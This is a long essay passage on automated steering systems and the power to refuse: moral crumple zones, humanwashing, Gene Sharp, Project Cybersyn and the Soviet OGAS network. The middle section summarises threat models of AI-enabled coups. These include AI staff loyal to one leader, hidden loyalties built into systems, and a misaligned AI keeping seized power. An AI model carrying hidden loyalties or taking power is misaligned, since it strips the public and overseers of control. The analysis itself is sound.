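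In the example, the board couldn't impose 35 minutes by itself if the new version took effect only once 600 of the 900 riders had installed it, even though the phones would exchange the same kinds of messages as before. The internet's history supports this qualification to Galloway's argument. Engineers published a replacement for the internet's main addressing protocol in 1998, but more than 20 years later much of the network still used the old one because thousands of separate operators felt no urgency to switch. Rules that everybody must follow give power to whoever can change them, which sometimes includes the people who have to install the change.

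Ji (2026) raises a similar worry about AI advice in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, arguing that a system that ranks paths and assesses people's fit for them can keep the outward signs of choice while weakening people's ability to form and revise their own aims. The argument is philosophical and concerns life-changing choices such as a career, but something similar could happen at the delivery company. Its app might offer each rider three shifts, with the one that suits the company at the top. The company could show that riders chose freely every day, even though all three shifts had the same time limit.

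### The person who takes the blame

The person inside an automated system may also protect the centre by taking the blame when the system causes harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the moral crumple zone, in a 2019 article of that title. She argued that the nearest human operator may absorb the moral and legal blame, protecting the technology and the organization behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her cases include the Air France crash of 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on a design that had left them so unprepared.

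A later crash supports Elish's idea but also shows its limits. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that Uber's software did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and that Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Vasquez had been looking at a phone, and the investigators thought an attentive driver would probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe. She therefore had some control, but Elish's idea still fits because she had no part in designing the software or disabling the brakes and was the only one to face criminal charges.

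In the delivery company, the supervisor who approves the software's weekly changes is the person at risk. If the software proposes 400 changes and the supervisor has an hour to review them, each gets nine seconds. The supervisor's signature still lets the board say the plan was approved, and when a rider dies on a route that one of those changes shortened, the company can produce that signature and blame the supervisor.

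The supervisor can also be useful to the company before anything goes wrong. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title word, by analogy with greenwashing, for language that makes a system look as good as possible by mentioning a human in the loop without disclosing what that human can do. They trace part of the confusion to two meanings of the word "loop". If a colleague keeps you in the loop, you receive information and normally don't have to act on it. In an engineer's control loop, measurements travel one way and instructions travel back. A company can truthfully say that a supervisor is in the loop because she gets a daily report, and let its customers assume that she controls the system.

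Wilson and colleagues also argue that "loop" is a poor word for decision systems in general, because a decision usually doesn't flow back to where the information came from. This describes a single loan refusal better than it describes delivery software, which measures the results of its own instructions. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't count how often companies humanwash. But their paper suggests a practical way to find out, which is to ask what effect the human is supposed to have on the decision and whether anybody has evidence of it.

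Wilson and colleagues also show that a nominal human can have legal consequences. European data protection law gives people special protections against decisions based "solely on automated processing", so a company may avoid these rules by adding a person to the process, even if that person changes nothing. Wilson and colleagues cite Ben Green, whose survey of oversight rules concluded that such rules can legitimize flawed government algorithms. Courts and regulators have partly closed this loophole. The UK's data protection regulator says human input must be meaningful. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, so having a bank clerk merely pass on the result no longer exempts the system from the law.

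Even a supervisor with real power may not help the people the system directs. Ji observes that researchers on human oversight usually study whether the professional operating the system exercises good judgment, and pay less attention to whether the person subject to that judgment can question or reshape it. A supervisor who carefully rejects half of the software's changes does constrain the software, but the riders still have no say unless the supervisor has some reason to reject the changes they object to.

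Governments also give assurances of this kind. After US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, the White House announced that both had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The announcement did not specify what control would require. An officer who chooses to order a launch controls it, but a government might also claim human control when an officer has only a few seconds to object to a computer's recommendation.

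### A promise that people can enforce

Defenders of participation can fairly reply that a centre that wants legitimacy has to make its promise in public, and people can then demand that it keep the promise. Model Cities is again the best example, because Arnstein reported successes there as well as shams. Federal rules required cities to give residents access to decision-making, which many mayors took as permission to use residents only as advisers. In Philadelphia, officials wrote an application of more than 400 pages and then asked community leaders to endorse it. The leaders threatened to organize a protest against it unless they got time to revise it.

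They came back with a new section on citizen participation, and the city included it word for word. It gave the residents' organization, the Area Wide Council, five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month for its own staff. No plan could go to the city council until the residents had reviewed it and both sides had negotiated their differences. In New Haven, the residents who had sat through the show of hands later demanded control of the programme. They won 11 of the 21 seats on the board and $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant, which paid for planners they chose themselves.

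These residents could bargain because their presence lent authority to the centre. The cities wanted federal money and needed to show that residents had taken part, so an angry neighbourhood could threaten the grant. The promise of participation was rarely enough by itself. Every city in the programme had the same federal rules, but Arnstein counted only about 15 of the first 75 that shared power to any significant degree, and in all but one of those, residents had forced the city to negotiate. A promise may also come with conditions that make it almost impossible to use, such as Facebook's turnout rule for its user votes.

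In 1969 Philadelphia reduced the role of the residents' Area Wide Council without consulting it, and the federal housing department accepted the change. The council sued. In *North City Area-Wide Council v. Romney* (1970), a federal appeals court held that the department had broken the law, because Congress had required citizen participation and a change that large needed it. The judges added that the law entitled residents to consultation and negotiation on major decisions, but not to a veto.

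## The case that only the power to refuse constrains

The court that sided with Philadelphia's residents gave them a right to negotiate but no veto. For people who think that only the power to refuse constrains, the lack of a veto matters more than the right to negotiate. Officials can listen to residents and then go ahead anyway, unless they need something that the residents can withhold. This idea began as a theory about tyrants, long before cybernetics.

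### Rulers and the people who obey them

The French lawyer Étienne de La Boétie wrote *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* in about 1552, when he was a student. He asked why whole nations put up with a tyrant who has "no other power than the power they give him". Part of his answer was habit, and the rest was a chain of people who profit from the tyranny. Five or six have the ruler's ear, six hundred profit under them, and another six thousand run the provinces and the finances for the six hundred. The tyrant needs all of these people, but each has a reason to keep serving him. In total, he thought, almost as many people gain from tyranny as would prefer liberty.

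The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned this thought into a theory of nonviolent struggle. *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (Sharp, 1990) lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, the number of people who cooperate, their skills, their habits and beliefs, material resources, and the ability to punish. People supply all of these and can withdraw them. Even punishment needs police who will inflict it and a public that fears it. Sharp adds that the more extensive and detailed a ruler's control is, the more help it requires. For example, a delivery company that wanted to time every step of every trip would once have needed many supervisors, who could have refused.

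### What refusal needs

General discontent isn't enough. People who want to stop a steering loop by refusing to take part in it need four things:

1. The loop must be unable to run without them. In Sharp's account, refusal thwarts rulers in proportion to how many people and institutions refuse and how far the rulers depend on them.
2. They must be able to act together. Sharp warns that a united ruling minority can deal with unorganized subjects "one by one", which is why he puts so much weight on independent bodies such as churches, unions and towns.
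3. They must be able to bear the cost, whether that is a week without pay or a prison sentence, for longer than the centre can bear the disruption.
4. The centre must be unable to replace them quickly.

Simple arithmetic shows how automation affects the first condition. Suppose the delivery company has 1,000 posts and needs any 700 of them filled to keep running. It can lose 300 people, but the 301st refusal stops it. In general, a company that has *N* posts and needs *K* of them filled stops after *N* − *K* + 1 refusals.

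If machines take over *m* of the 1,000 posts and never refuse, the 301 refusals still needed must come from the remaining 1,000 − *m* people. The share of them who must refuse is then 301/(1,000 − *m*).

| Posts held by machines | People left | Refusals needed | Share of people who must refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 301 | 30% |
| 500 | 500 | 301 | 60% |
| 600 | 400 | 301 | 75% |
| 699 | 301 | 301 | 100% |
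| 700 | 300 | No number is enough | None |

If 40% of the staff are angry enough to refuse, they stop the all-human company with 99 people to spare. At the half-automated company, the same 40% is 200 people, 101 too few to stop it. With 699 machines, the staff could stop the company only if every one of them refused. People therefore lose most of their power to refuse well before the machines can run the company alone.

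Replacements have a similar effect. If the company can bring in 100 new people before the refusal hurts it, 401 people have to refuse, which is 40% of the original staff or 80% of the half-automated one.

Real posts aren't interchangeable, although the table treats them as if they were. If the company needs eight of its ten software engineers to keep dispatch running, any three of them can stop it. The power to refuse belongs to whoever holds the scarce posts, and they may want something quite different from everybody else. The truck owners who struck in Chile in October 1972 held such posts.

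### Objections to Sharp

Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, accepts that Sharp's theory is useful to activists but thinks it leaves out much of how power works. The theory divides society into rulers and subjects, which suits a dictatorship better than a bureaucracy such as a company or a ministry, where nearly everyone has both superiors and subordinates. Workers who might walk out together differ in pay, status, sex and ethnicity, and many benefit from the system that exploits them. Employers can often hire others in their place. Male dominance also has no single ruler from whom women could withdraw their consent, and McGuinness (1993), in *Gene Sharp's theory of power*, later gave a feminist critique of the idea of consent.

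Independent organizations do not always help their members refuse, either. Martin gives the example of trade unions, which workers set up against fierce opposition from employers, but which may later oppose strikes that their own members start. Such a union is a convenient partner for the centre, much as the farm lobby was for the Tennessee Valley Authority.

Even a successful refusal may not bring about what the refusers hoped for. Iranians brought down the Shah in 1978 and 1979 largely by nonviolent means, and early in the revolution there were moves towards equality for women, but a new system of centralized repression soon followed. Martin attributes this partly to the bureaucracy and army that the new rulers inherited. Chin and colleagues make the related point that people can lose control without an AI gaining it. Likewise, the 301 people who stop the delivery company by striking take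 control away from the board, but they don't gain the ability to run deliveries on a 50-minute limit.

Martin defends Sharp by arguing that experienced activists usually know the local divisions and alliances already, so they can supply what the theory lacks. That seems right for a campaign against an obvious opponent, but it helps less in a steering loop whose staff can't tell who set the target.

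The Dutch scholar Koen Koch objected in 1984 that modern states have gathered so much power into their own machinery that losing popular support would barely affect them. Martin replies that the machinery consists of people, and that the ruler also needs the consent of police, soldiers and officials. This is a good answer as long as people do those jobs.

### When institutions stop needing people

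*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when societies no longer need people. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also need human labour and thought to function, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to work. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without that need.

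On this argument, once AI can do most work better or more cheaply, a firm that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't. Strikes lose their force because employers can use AI instead. Wages have made up about 60% of US national income for more than a century, and if that share falls towards zero, people also lose most of their influence as customers.

States come under similar pressure. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has reasons to school them and grant them rights. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might resemble them. If its security forces were largely automated, they could no longer refuse an order to put down a protest, and better surveillance might let the government stop the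 protest before it began.

On this account, taxing AI companies to pay everybody an income would replace lost wages but make citizens depend on the state they used to fund. People living on a government payment would also find it harder to bear the consequences of defying the government, which could weaken the third condition for refusal.

People as a whole could lose their leverage without any plot, even if each AI system did exactly what its user asked. The evidence for this consists of incentives and historical parallels, and the parallels are mixed. Norway was already a democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it remained one, although it also continued to tax its citizens. Institutions may outlast some of the leverage people had when they built them.

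Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as onlookers. Their model contains feedback that worsens the trend but none that slows it. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, expects organized resistance and possibly violent conflict. He cites the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and notes that the workers AI threatens today are often skilled professionals who may be better placed to organize. He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union, with its tradition of protecting workers, might absorb the shock differently from the United States or China.

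People probably will resist, and *Gradual Disempowerment* says little about how. But resistance succeeds partly through leverage that the paper expects to disappear. Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Hollywood's writers did better in 2023, when they went on strike and won limits on the use of AI while the studios still needed their scripts. The two papers are therefore compatible if people resist early enough. In the table, 301 refusals are far easier to find among 1,000 people than among 400, and those who refuse could win a contract or a law that still protects them later. Somebody would then have to enforce it against a centre that no longer needed them.

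### A coup with few accomplices

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power without anyone intending it. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider deliberate seizures of power. A general who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers who will join in or stand aside, and officials who will keep the country running afterwards. These are the six hundred and six thousand in La Boétie's account. If AI systems could do the work of these soldiers and officials, a handful of people could seize power, even in an established democracy.

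The report describes several ways AI could replace the people in a state's machinery who might refuse. A head of state could staff the army or the civil service with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Somebody at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into a system that governments then adopt. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for planning, hacking and weapons design before anybody else had a comparable defence. In each case Martin's answer to Koch fails, because the state's machinery no longer consists of such people. But armies still consist mostly of people, so this part of the argument is a forecast.

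The report proposes, as one remedy, designing AI systems that refuse to help with a coup. The power to refuse would then move from the soldiers to the software. This safeguard would be weaker if the person planning the coup could retrain the software, so the proposal depends on arrangements in which several independent parties can inspect the systems and none can change them alone.

In a discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objects that the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power on their behalf, and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. A misaligned system could then very easily keep the power for itself. The plotters would no longer depend on soldiers, but they would depend completely on something they might understand less well. That gives a careful plotter a reason to hesitate, but it should not reassure the public, which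 loses its say whether the plotters or the AI end up in charge.

### Being needed without having a veto

AI development still needs people. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). But people already write much less of the code. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that AI generated 75% of Google's new code in April 2026, up from 50% in the autumn of 2025, subject to engineers' approval. AI development may also be coming to need less human steering. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in its growing capabilities.

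The 88% is the share of changes that need a human, so it doesn't show how many engineers would have to refuse to stop the work. Suppose a laboratory makes 1,000 changes a week, of which 880 need a human. If each engineer can steer ten of them, the laboratory needs 88 engineers. If better tools let each engineer steer 40, it needs only 22, though the share is still 88%. The smaller group might find it easier to agree on a refusal, and each member might be harder to replace. But a laboratory that already employed 88 engineers could then lose 66 of them and carry on.

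An engineer who is needed for a change does not necessarily decide whether it happens. If she thinks it is dangerous and declines to work on it, her manager can give it to a colleague. The engineers could stop it by all walking out, but that would also stop the other 879 changes, most of which they may support. Because a walkout is costly and indiscriminate, people tend to save it for serious grievances, and the centre can get its way on smaller matters. A works council with a legal right to veto a particular decision can block that decision alone, without anybody losing a day's pay, provided that a court will enforce the right.

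But the threat of refusal can be enough. If managers know that a project would make the engineers walk out, they may never propose it. The engineers then constrain the laboratory without a refusal on record, so this kind of power is hard to observe from outside.

### Common ground with the other two views

People who see participation as a check also start from the centre's dependence on the riders, and their best defence already relied on the riders' willingness to withhold their effort. But they think that even in ordinary times, riders shape the loop every day through what they notice and how they respond, whereas on the third view riders shape it only if they could stop responding and the board knows they could.

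Critics of legitimation, like supporters of the third view, distrust committees that can only advise. But Sharp counts authority among the sources of a ruler's power, so people who give the centre authority by taking part can also withdraw it, as Philadelphia's community leaders threatened to do.

The word "only" is harder to defend. Denver's residents had no power to refuse, yet they pass the test of constraint because their explanation changed the planners' minds. A defender of the third view can answer that the planners were free to ignore them, and that people need protection most when the centre doesn't want to listen. This is a narrower claim about which constraints survive a conflict. It is compatible with information and argument changing a loop's course while the centre is willing to listen.

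## Who set the targets in Chilean and Soviet planning networks

People in two socialist countries, Chile and the Soviet Union, drew up plans to steer whole economies by computer. Chile's president asked for a network that workers would help to run, so it is a good place to look for participation that constrains the system. The Soviet plan left the targets with the state, but ministries and factory managers inside the planning system had their own ways to resist.

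*Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) is a history of Project Cybersyn, the Chilean network. The British cyberneticist Stafford Beer and a Chilean team worked on the network from 1971 to 1973 to regulate the industries that President Salvador Allende's government was nationalizing.

### What Allende asked for

By the end of 1971 the Chilean government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other private companies, and it was struggling to manage them. It replaced their managers with appointees called interventors, and divided these posts equally among the governing parties, regardless of how much talent each had to offer. In some firms, workers refused to listen to a manager from a party other than their own.

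Before anyone connected a factory to a computer, workers had also affected which firms the state took over, though they had no official channel for doing so. They sometimes seized their factories against President Allende's explicit wishes, and fewer than a quarter of the firms expropriated in his first year in office had been on the government's list.

Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer, held a senior post at CORFO, the state development agency in charge of nationalization. He knew Beer's work because he had worked for Beer's consultancy as a student, and in July 1971 he wrote to Beer for advice. Beer explained his plan to Allende that November. According to Medina, Allende demanded a system that would decentralize power, involve workers and avoid bureaucracy. Beer had reserved the top level of his model for the president, but when he got to it, Allende leaned back and said, "At last,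 *el pueblo*" (the people).

Beer took this remark as democratic, and it may have been. But Allende often equated his own leadership with the rule of the people, so he may also have meant that the president would sit at the top on their behalf. On another occasion, Allende said he favoured a centralized economy in which companies would have to conform to government planning.

### Beer's five levels

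Beer's viable system model, which he based on the human nervous system, describes what any organization needs to survive. For a Chilean state enterprise with several plants, the model's levels were as follows.

| Level | Who or what occupies it | Its job |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The interventor | Sets the enterprise's direction and required levels of production |
| 4 | A new planning office | Prepares for the future, and links daily operations with the top |
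| 3 | The director of operations | Keeps the plants running normally |
| 2 | A communication channel | Carries figures between the plants and up to the director |
| 1 | The individual plants | Produce goods, and run themselves within set limits |

The lower three levels handled everyday problems, so the top two didn't have to. Beer divided the work this way to respect Ashby's law, since no interventor could respond to everything that might go wrong in every plant.

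Beer thought the same five levels recurred at every scale. A plant had five levels, and so did the whole state sector, where committees for each industry were level 1 and CORFO's senior managers were level 5. An interventor who set an enterprise's target therefore worked within limits set from above. Beer held that only the top level could settle conflicts between the freedom of one part and the welfare of the whole.

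Herman Schwember, a member of the team, later drew the model with a worker at both level 1 and level 5. In the actual enterprises, the government appointed the person at level 5, so the drawing showed what the team hoped for.

### What the team built

Cybersyn had four parts. The first, Cybernet, was a network of telex machines, which sent typed messages over a line. The team built it by extending a network previously used to track satellites, and sometimes won over factory managers by promising them a free telex. The second, Cyberstride, was a set of programs that checked the figures the factories sent. The third, CHECO, was a simulator of the Chilean economy on which officials could try out a policy before adopting it. The fourth was an operations room with seven chairs in a circle, surrounded by screens.

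The team had time on only one mainframe computer, and had to switch to a less busy one when delays passed 48 hours. Beer's early reports described real-time control, but each firm could send data only once a day. The simulator never got beyond experiments. The team finished a prototype of the operations room in December 1972, but it never became operational. By May 1973, 26.7% of the nationalized industries, which earned half of the sector's revenue, had joined the system to some degree. The government regularly used only the telex network.

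### One figure out of range

Suppose a textile mill normally weaves between 9,000 and 11,000 metres of cloth a day, but weaves only 7,500 on Tuesday.

1. Somebody at the enterprise sends Tuesday's figures by telex.
2. Cyberstride compares each figure with its normal range and with past trends. It discards the figures that are in range. The 7,500 metres trigger a warning, which Beer called an algedonic signal, after the Greek words for pain and pleasure.
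3. Only the enterprise's interventor receives the warning. He now has a set recovery time, say five days, to deal with the problem however he likes.
4. If output is back above 9,000 metres within five days, nobody higher up hears about it.
5. If it isn't, the Cyberstride team alerts the committee for the textile industry. A problem that the committee can't solve goes to CORFO's general managers, then to the operations room, and finally to CORFO's senior management.

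Engineers and operations researchers from CORFO and a state technology institute visited the plants, met workers and managers, and picked about five critical figures for each plant. They also set the recovery times, which determined how long each firm had before a warning moved up. Beer called this work "designing freedom", a fairly literal description. In a hypothetical case, the interventor at the mill can clear 50 of every 100 warnings within two days, 80 within five and 95 within ten.

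| Recovery time | Problems the enterprise settles alone | Problems that reach the committee |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| 2 days | 50 | 50 |
| 5 days | 80 | 20 |
| 10 days | 95 | 5 |

The mill's looms and staff are the same in every row. An engineer who changes one number changes how often the mill's superiors get a reason to step in. The width of the normal range has a similar effect, because a range that started at 7,000 metres would have produced no warning on Tuesday.

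Beer argued that the right recovery time would give each enterprise as much autonomy as the stability of the whole allowed. A longer recovery time gives the enterprise more freedom but makes a serious problem more likely to spread to the factories waiting for its cloth. Engineers can estimate this trade-off, but deciding how much risk to accept for how much freedom is a political choice, even though Beer's argument makes it sound like a technical problem with a correct answer.

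The freedom also covered only how to get back into the range. If the weavers had decided that 7,500 metres was a sensible pace for a hot shed, Cyberstride would have treated their decision like a broken loom. They would have needed the interventor, and behind him CORFO, to change the required level of production. Beer may have been right that the design would let enterprises keep almost complete control of their operations, but that control belonged to whoever ran the enterprise.

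The flow charts included a measure of "social unease", the share of employees absent that day, which was meant to capture what workers felt. A weaver who stayed at home in protest would have raised this number and might have helped set off a warning. The committee would then have learned that something was wrong at the mill, but not what the weavers wanted.

Enterprises were left alone partly because senior managers couldn't attend to everything. That reason wouldn't apply to an AI system that could watch every loom in the country at once. It would grant an enterprise a recovery time only if somebody with power over the system's rules valued the enterprise's freedom for its own sake or thought the people on the spot would do better.

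### In the factories

The engineers had explicit instructions to build their factory models with committees of workers, but Medina found that they often did the opposite. Some were condescending to the workers, and others ignored them and dealt directly with management. They also tended to present the project as purely technical, which avoided arguments about labour. The team drew up training programmes to teach workers to use the new tools, but these ended before they could have much effect. Most workers never knew the system existed.

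The choice of the five figures determined what would count as a problem. A committee of weavers might have added injuries or the temperature in the shed. Beer came to a similar view as the project went on, and argued in a report and in a letter to Allende that workers should learn to make the models themselves. Schwember took the more common line in a later paper, arguing that workers should have feedback channels to every level of the system but should also accept expert advice, so as to "avoid confusion of their role".

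The recovery times may not have protected even the interventors. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, recalled that his office received the enterprises' figures every afternoon, ran them through the computer and sent the results to CORFO's telex room without notifying the interventors. If he was right, the mill was in the first row of the table as far as information went, because CORFO could see all 100 problems as soon as the mill's manager could, although it didn't necessarily act on them. This is one engineer's memory, about thirty years later, of a system that was still being built.

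MADEMSA, which made electrical appliances, is a better example. Its interventor, Raimundo Beca, said that charting the vital figures motivated the employees, who used them as a basis for bonuses and to encourage collective instead of individual output. Beca also ran the state computing agency, so he had reasons to like the project. When he left, the factory stopped all work on Cybersyn, so the workers lost a useful tool once they no longer had a manager who believed in it.

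Tomás Kohn, who modelled textile factories for the team, told Beer in April 1973 that he hadn't met a manager who was really motivated by the project's central idea. He wrote that managers accepted the work as long as it gave them the means for "a more effective traditional management". He worried that it might end in more bureaucracy.

The designers of the operations room made a similar assumption about who would be in charge. Beer expected that the men sitting in it wouldn't be able to type, so the designers replaced keyboards with large buttons that users could thump to make a point. Beer said this removed "the girl between themselves and the machinery", and he thought it would also make the room suitable for committees of workers. Medina argues that the designers were picturing men in power, and that their idea of a worker included men who ran looms but not women who typed.

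### Two hundred trucks

In October 1972 an association of 40,000 independent truckers went on strike to prevent the creation of a state-owned competitor. Shopkeepers, bank clerks and professional associations joined them to try to shut down the economy and threaten the government's survival. Flores set up an emergency centre, where Cybersyn's staff and senior officials followed about 2,000 telex messages a day from across the country. Gustavo Silva, who was in charge of energy at CORFO, credited the network with coordinating 200 loyal trucks to counter the effects of 40,000 drivers striking.

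Two hundred trucks couldn't carry the loads of 40,000, but they could make the most urgent trips if somebody knew which trips those were and where each truck was. The government got that information by telex, so it needed fewer drivers to get through the month. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on withdrawn cooperation as a check, because better information can partly make up for missing drivers.

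The evidence comes mainly from people who ran the emergency centre, and it doesn't show that the government would have fallen without the telex. Even with an excellent network, the government had to make a concession to the strikers, who controlled most of the trucks. Allende brought three senior military officers into his cabinet to end the strike.

The telex network would have been just as useful against a strike by weavers, though many readers will sympathize with Allende in this case because the strikers opposed an elected government and many of them owned their trucks. The network also made the project's staff more powerful. Allende appointed Flores minister of the economy, and Schwember wrote that the growth of the team's influence had "exceeded our best imagination". The government had previously waited six months for statistics, but now it received a daily report on production, transport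 and points of crisis, based on data a few days old.

### Meters for the public

Beer wanted to go beyond factories. His Project Cyberfolk would have put meters in a representative sample of Chilean homes so people could show pleasure or displeasure while a politician spoke on television. The signals would have gone to the government or the studio in real time. Beer thought a government with this information would respond quickly to what people wanted instead of repressing them.

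The meter might have let viewers constrain the government, since a minister who saw displeasure rise during a speech about food rationing could have changed the policy that evening. But viewers could only react to speeches that others chose to give, much as New Haven residents could vote for a clinic but not write the proposal. A minister could also have used the meter to improve the speech while keeping the policy. If officials could trace the signals to particular homes, they could have used them to find out where their opponents lived.

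Beer saw this danger in Cybersyn as a whole. In April 1973 he warned that if people dismantled the invention and used only some of the tools, these "could become instruments of oppression". He had good reason to worry. According to Beer, members of Chile's opposition parties had written to congratulate him on the design, except for workers' participation. That year the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build similar systems.

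Beer concluded in his defence of the system that a country had to accept all of it. But the telex machines and software worked well without the workers' committees, so anyone who bought the system could leave out the committees, which were supposed to make it safe.

### Too central, or too short-lived to judge

The project drew harsh criticism as soon as the public heard of it in early 1973. A Chilean news magazine compared it to Orwell's Big Brother, and a right-wing one announced that the government was controlling people by computer. In Britain, *New Scientist* and *Science for People* called it overcentralized. Herb Grosch, an American computing expert who had advised Chile's previous government, called the whole concept "beastly" but refused to believe anybody could have built such a system in a few months.

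Grosch's doubt weakens the other accusation. With one shared mainframe and a few figures a day from each plant, nobody at CORFO could closely supervise individual workers. The critics exaggerated what the system could do in 1973, but they had a stronger case about what it might become, because CORFO received more information every month while the workers' training programmes were still plans.

In *On Socialist Cybernetics*, Buckermann severely criticizes both the Chilean and the Soviet projects. Cybernetic planning was supposed to replace part of the government of people with the administration of things, but the states that tried it grew stronger instead of withering away. This criticism fits the Soviet Union better than Chile, where the government that built Cybersyn lasted less than three years.

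Medina takes a position between these critics and Beer. Cybersyn tended to entrench the management practices that had kept workers powerless before Allende, but it also helped sustain a government that supported those workers and had sincerely tried to build its politics into the design. Medina reports no case of workers using the system to change a production target.

On 8 September 1973 Allende asked the Cybersyn team to move its operations room into the presidential palace. On 11 September the armed forces overthrew him, and he died that day. Officers tried to understand Cybersyn, failed, and dismantled the operations room.

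During a crisis, Beer's team first completed the parts of the system that let the centre see what was going on, and put off the parts that would have let workers answer back. Other governments under pressure would probably do the same. A defender of participation can fairly say that nobody tried it. We can't know whether trained workers would have used the simpler rooms, with blackboards instead of screens, that the team planned for every factory, or whether CORFO would have respected the recovery times once the software was finished.

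### Glushkov's plan for the Soviet economy

The Soviet project began earlier and was much larger. Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, proposed a national computer network called OGAS, the All-State Automated System. P2P Foundation's *OGAS* describes his 1962 design, which had one computer centre in Moscow, several hundred in other major cities and as many as 20,000 in factories and other workplaces. Glushkov expected it to take 30 years to complete.

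According to New East Digital Archive, authorized workers and managers in Glushkov's Soviet network would have entered data into a shared central database. They would not have set the targets. CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* says the system would still have made economic decisions through state plans instead of market prices, with computer models to make planning faster and smarter. Glushkov, like Beer, called his network decentralized, but he meant that the computing would happen in many places.

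In *Memoires of Victor Glushkov*, dictated in January 1982 shortly before his death, Glushkov describes running his own institute by what he called decentralized responsibility. He put a deputy in charge of allocating apartments to the staff. When employees complained to him about a decision, he refused to overturn it, because the deputy had spent an hour and a half on it and he himself would spend only five minutes. He admitted that the method worked with two levels of management but less well with three or more, because his deputies couldn't resist deciding everything themselves.

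OGAS would have had three levels of computer centres, with ministries above them. The story of Glushkov and his deputy also shows that delegation may offer little to the people at the bottom. The deputy gained real authority over housing, and Glushkov protected it by not interfering, so an employee with a bad apartment had nobody left to appeal to.

### How the ministries stopped it

Glushkov presented OGAS to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, on 1 October 1970. According to *Why the forgotten Soviet internet was doomed from the start* (2016), the finance minister objected that computers could already turn hen-house lights on and off, so there was no need to link them in a national network. Rumour had it that his real worry was losing power to the Central Statistical Agency. The leadership rejected the full proposal. Gateway to Russia's *How the USSR tried to create its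 internet in the 1960s* reports that officials had also complained about the plan's cost and its neglect of their departments' particular interests.

The historian Slava Gerovitch, whose article "InterNyet" is the starting point for much of the later work on OGAS, thinks government agencies were right to see the network as a threat, because a computer that made economic decisions would have taken those decisions away from somebody. His article *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009) describes how the agencies slowed the reform with repeated reviews and reorganizations until it stopped, rarely having to refuse it outright. When economists asked the Ministry of Defence to share the network it was building, the ministry replied that it already got all the money it asked for, and that if the two sides cooperated, neither would get any.

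Peters (2016), in *How Not to Network a Nation*, builds on Gerovitch's article but puts more weight on rivalry. He argues that Soviet institutions competed with one another without rules to restrain them, while public money and collaborative research produced ARPANET, the American forerunner of the internet. In his summary, "the capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists." The two explanations are broadly compatible, since a ministry could fear both losing rank and seeing another ministry gain. Santos Junior (2024), in *A Internyet comunista*, likewise concludes that opposition from some ministries directly affected the rejection.

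The Soviet economic network faced technical obstacles as well as political ones. The Moscow institute responsible for designing it got its first computer in 1967, a slow and unreliable machine that it had to install in a local high school. In 1968 all of Lithuania had nine computers. Connecting 20,000 workplaces would have been hard even if the ministries had been united.

The Soviet government brought computers into planning in the 1970s without changing who held power. In Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015), Gerovitch compares the industrial ministries to separate fiefdoms, each of which built its own system that couldn't exchange data with the others. The number of documents circulating in the economy rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s, or 3,000 for every citizen. According to Gerovitch's "InterNyet",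 quoted in *A lost cyber utopia* (2020), the reformers' basic weakness was that they hoped to reform the government with a tool whose purpose the government decided.

### Managers and their figures

Factory managers had less power than ministers, but planners depended on them for cooperation and information. Amusing Planet's *OGAS* (2026) quotes a manager who rejected a mathematically improved plan for distributing orders. Each state order came with money for his factory's wages, and orders for narrow pipes brought more than other orders.

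An invented example shows his problem. Two plants each make 100 tonnes of narrow pipe and 100 tonnes of wide pipe. The state provides 60 roubles in wages for a tonne of narrow pipe and 40 for a tonne of wide, so each plant has 10,000 roubles for wages. A computer calculates that the country would save money if the first plant made all the wide pipe and the second all the narrow. But the first plant's wage fund would drop to 8,000 roubles while the second's rose to 12,000, so the first manager would be foolish to agree. The real manager said that the state would have to reform its entire management system before he could accept.

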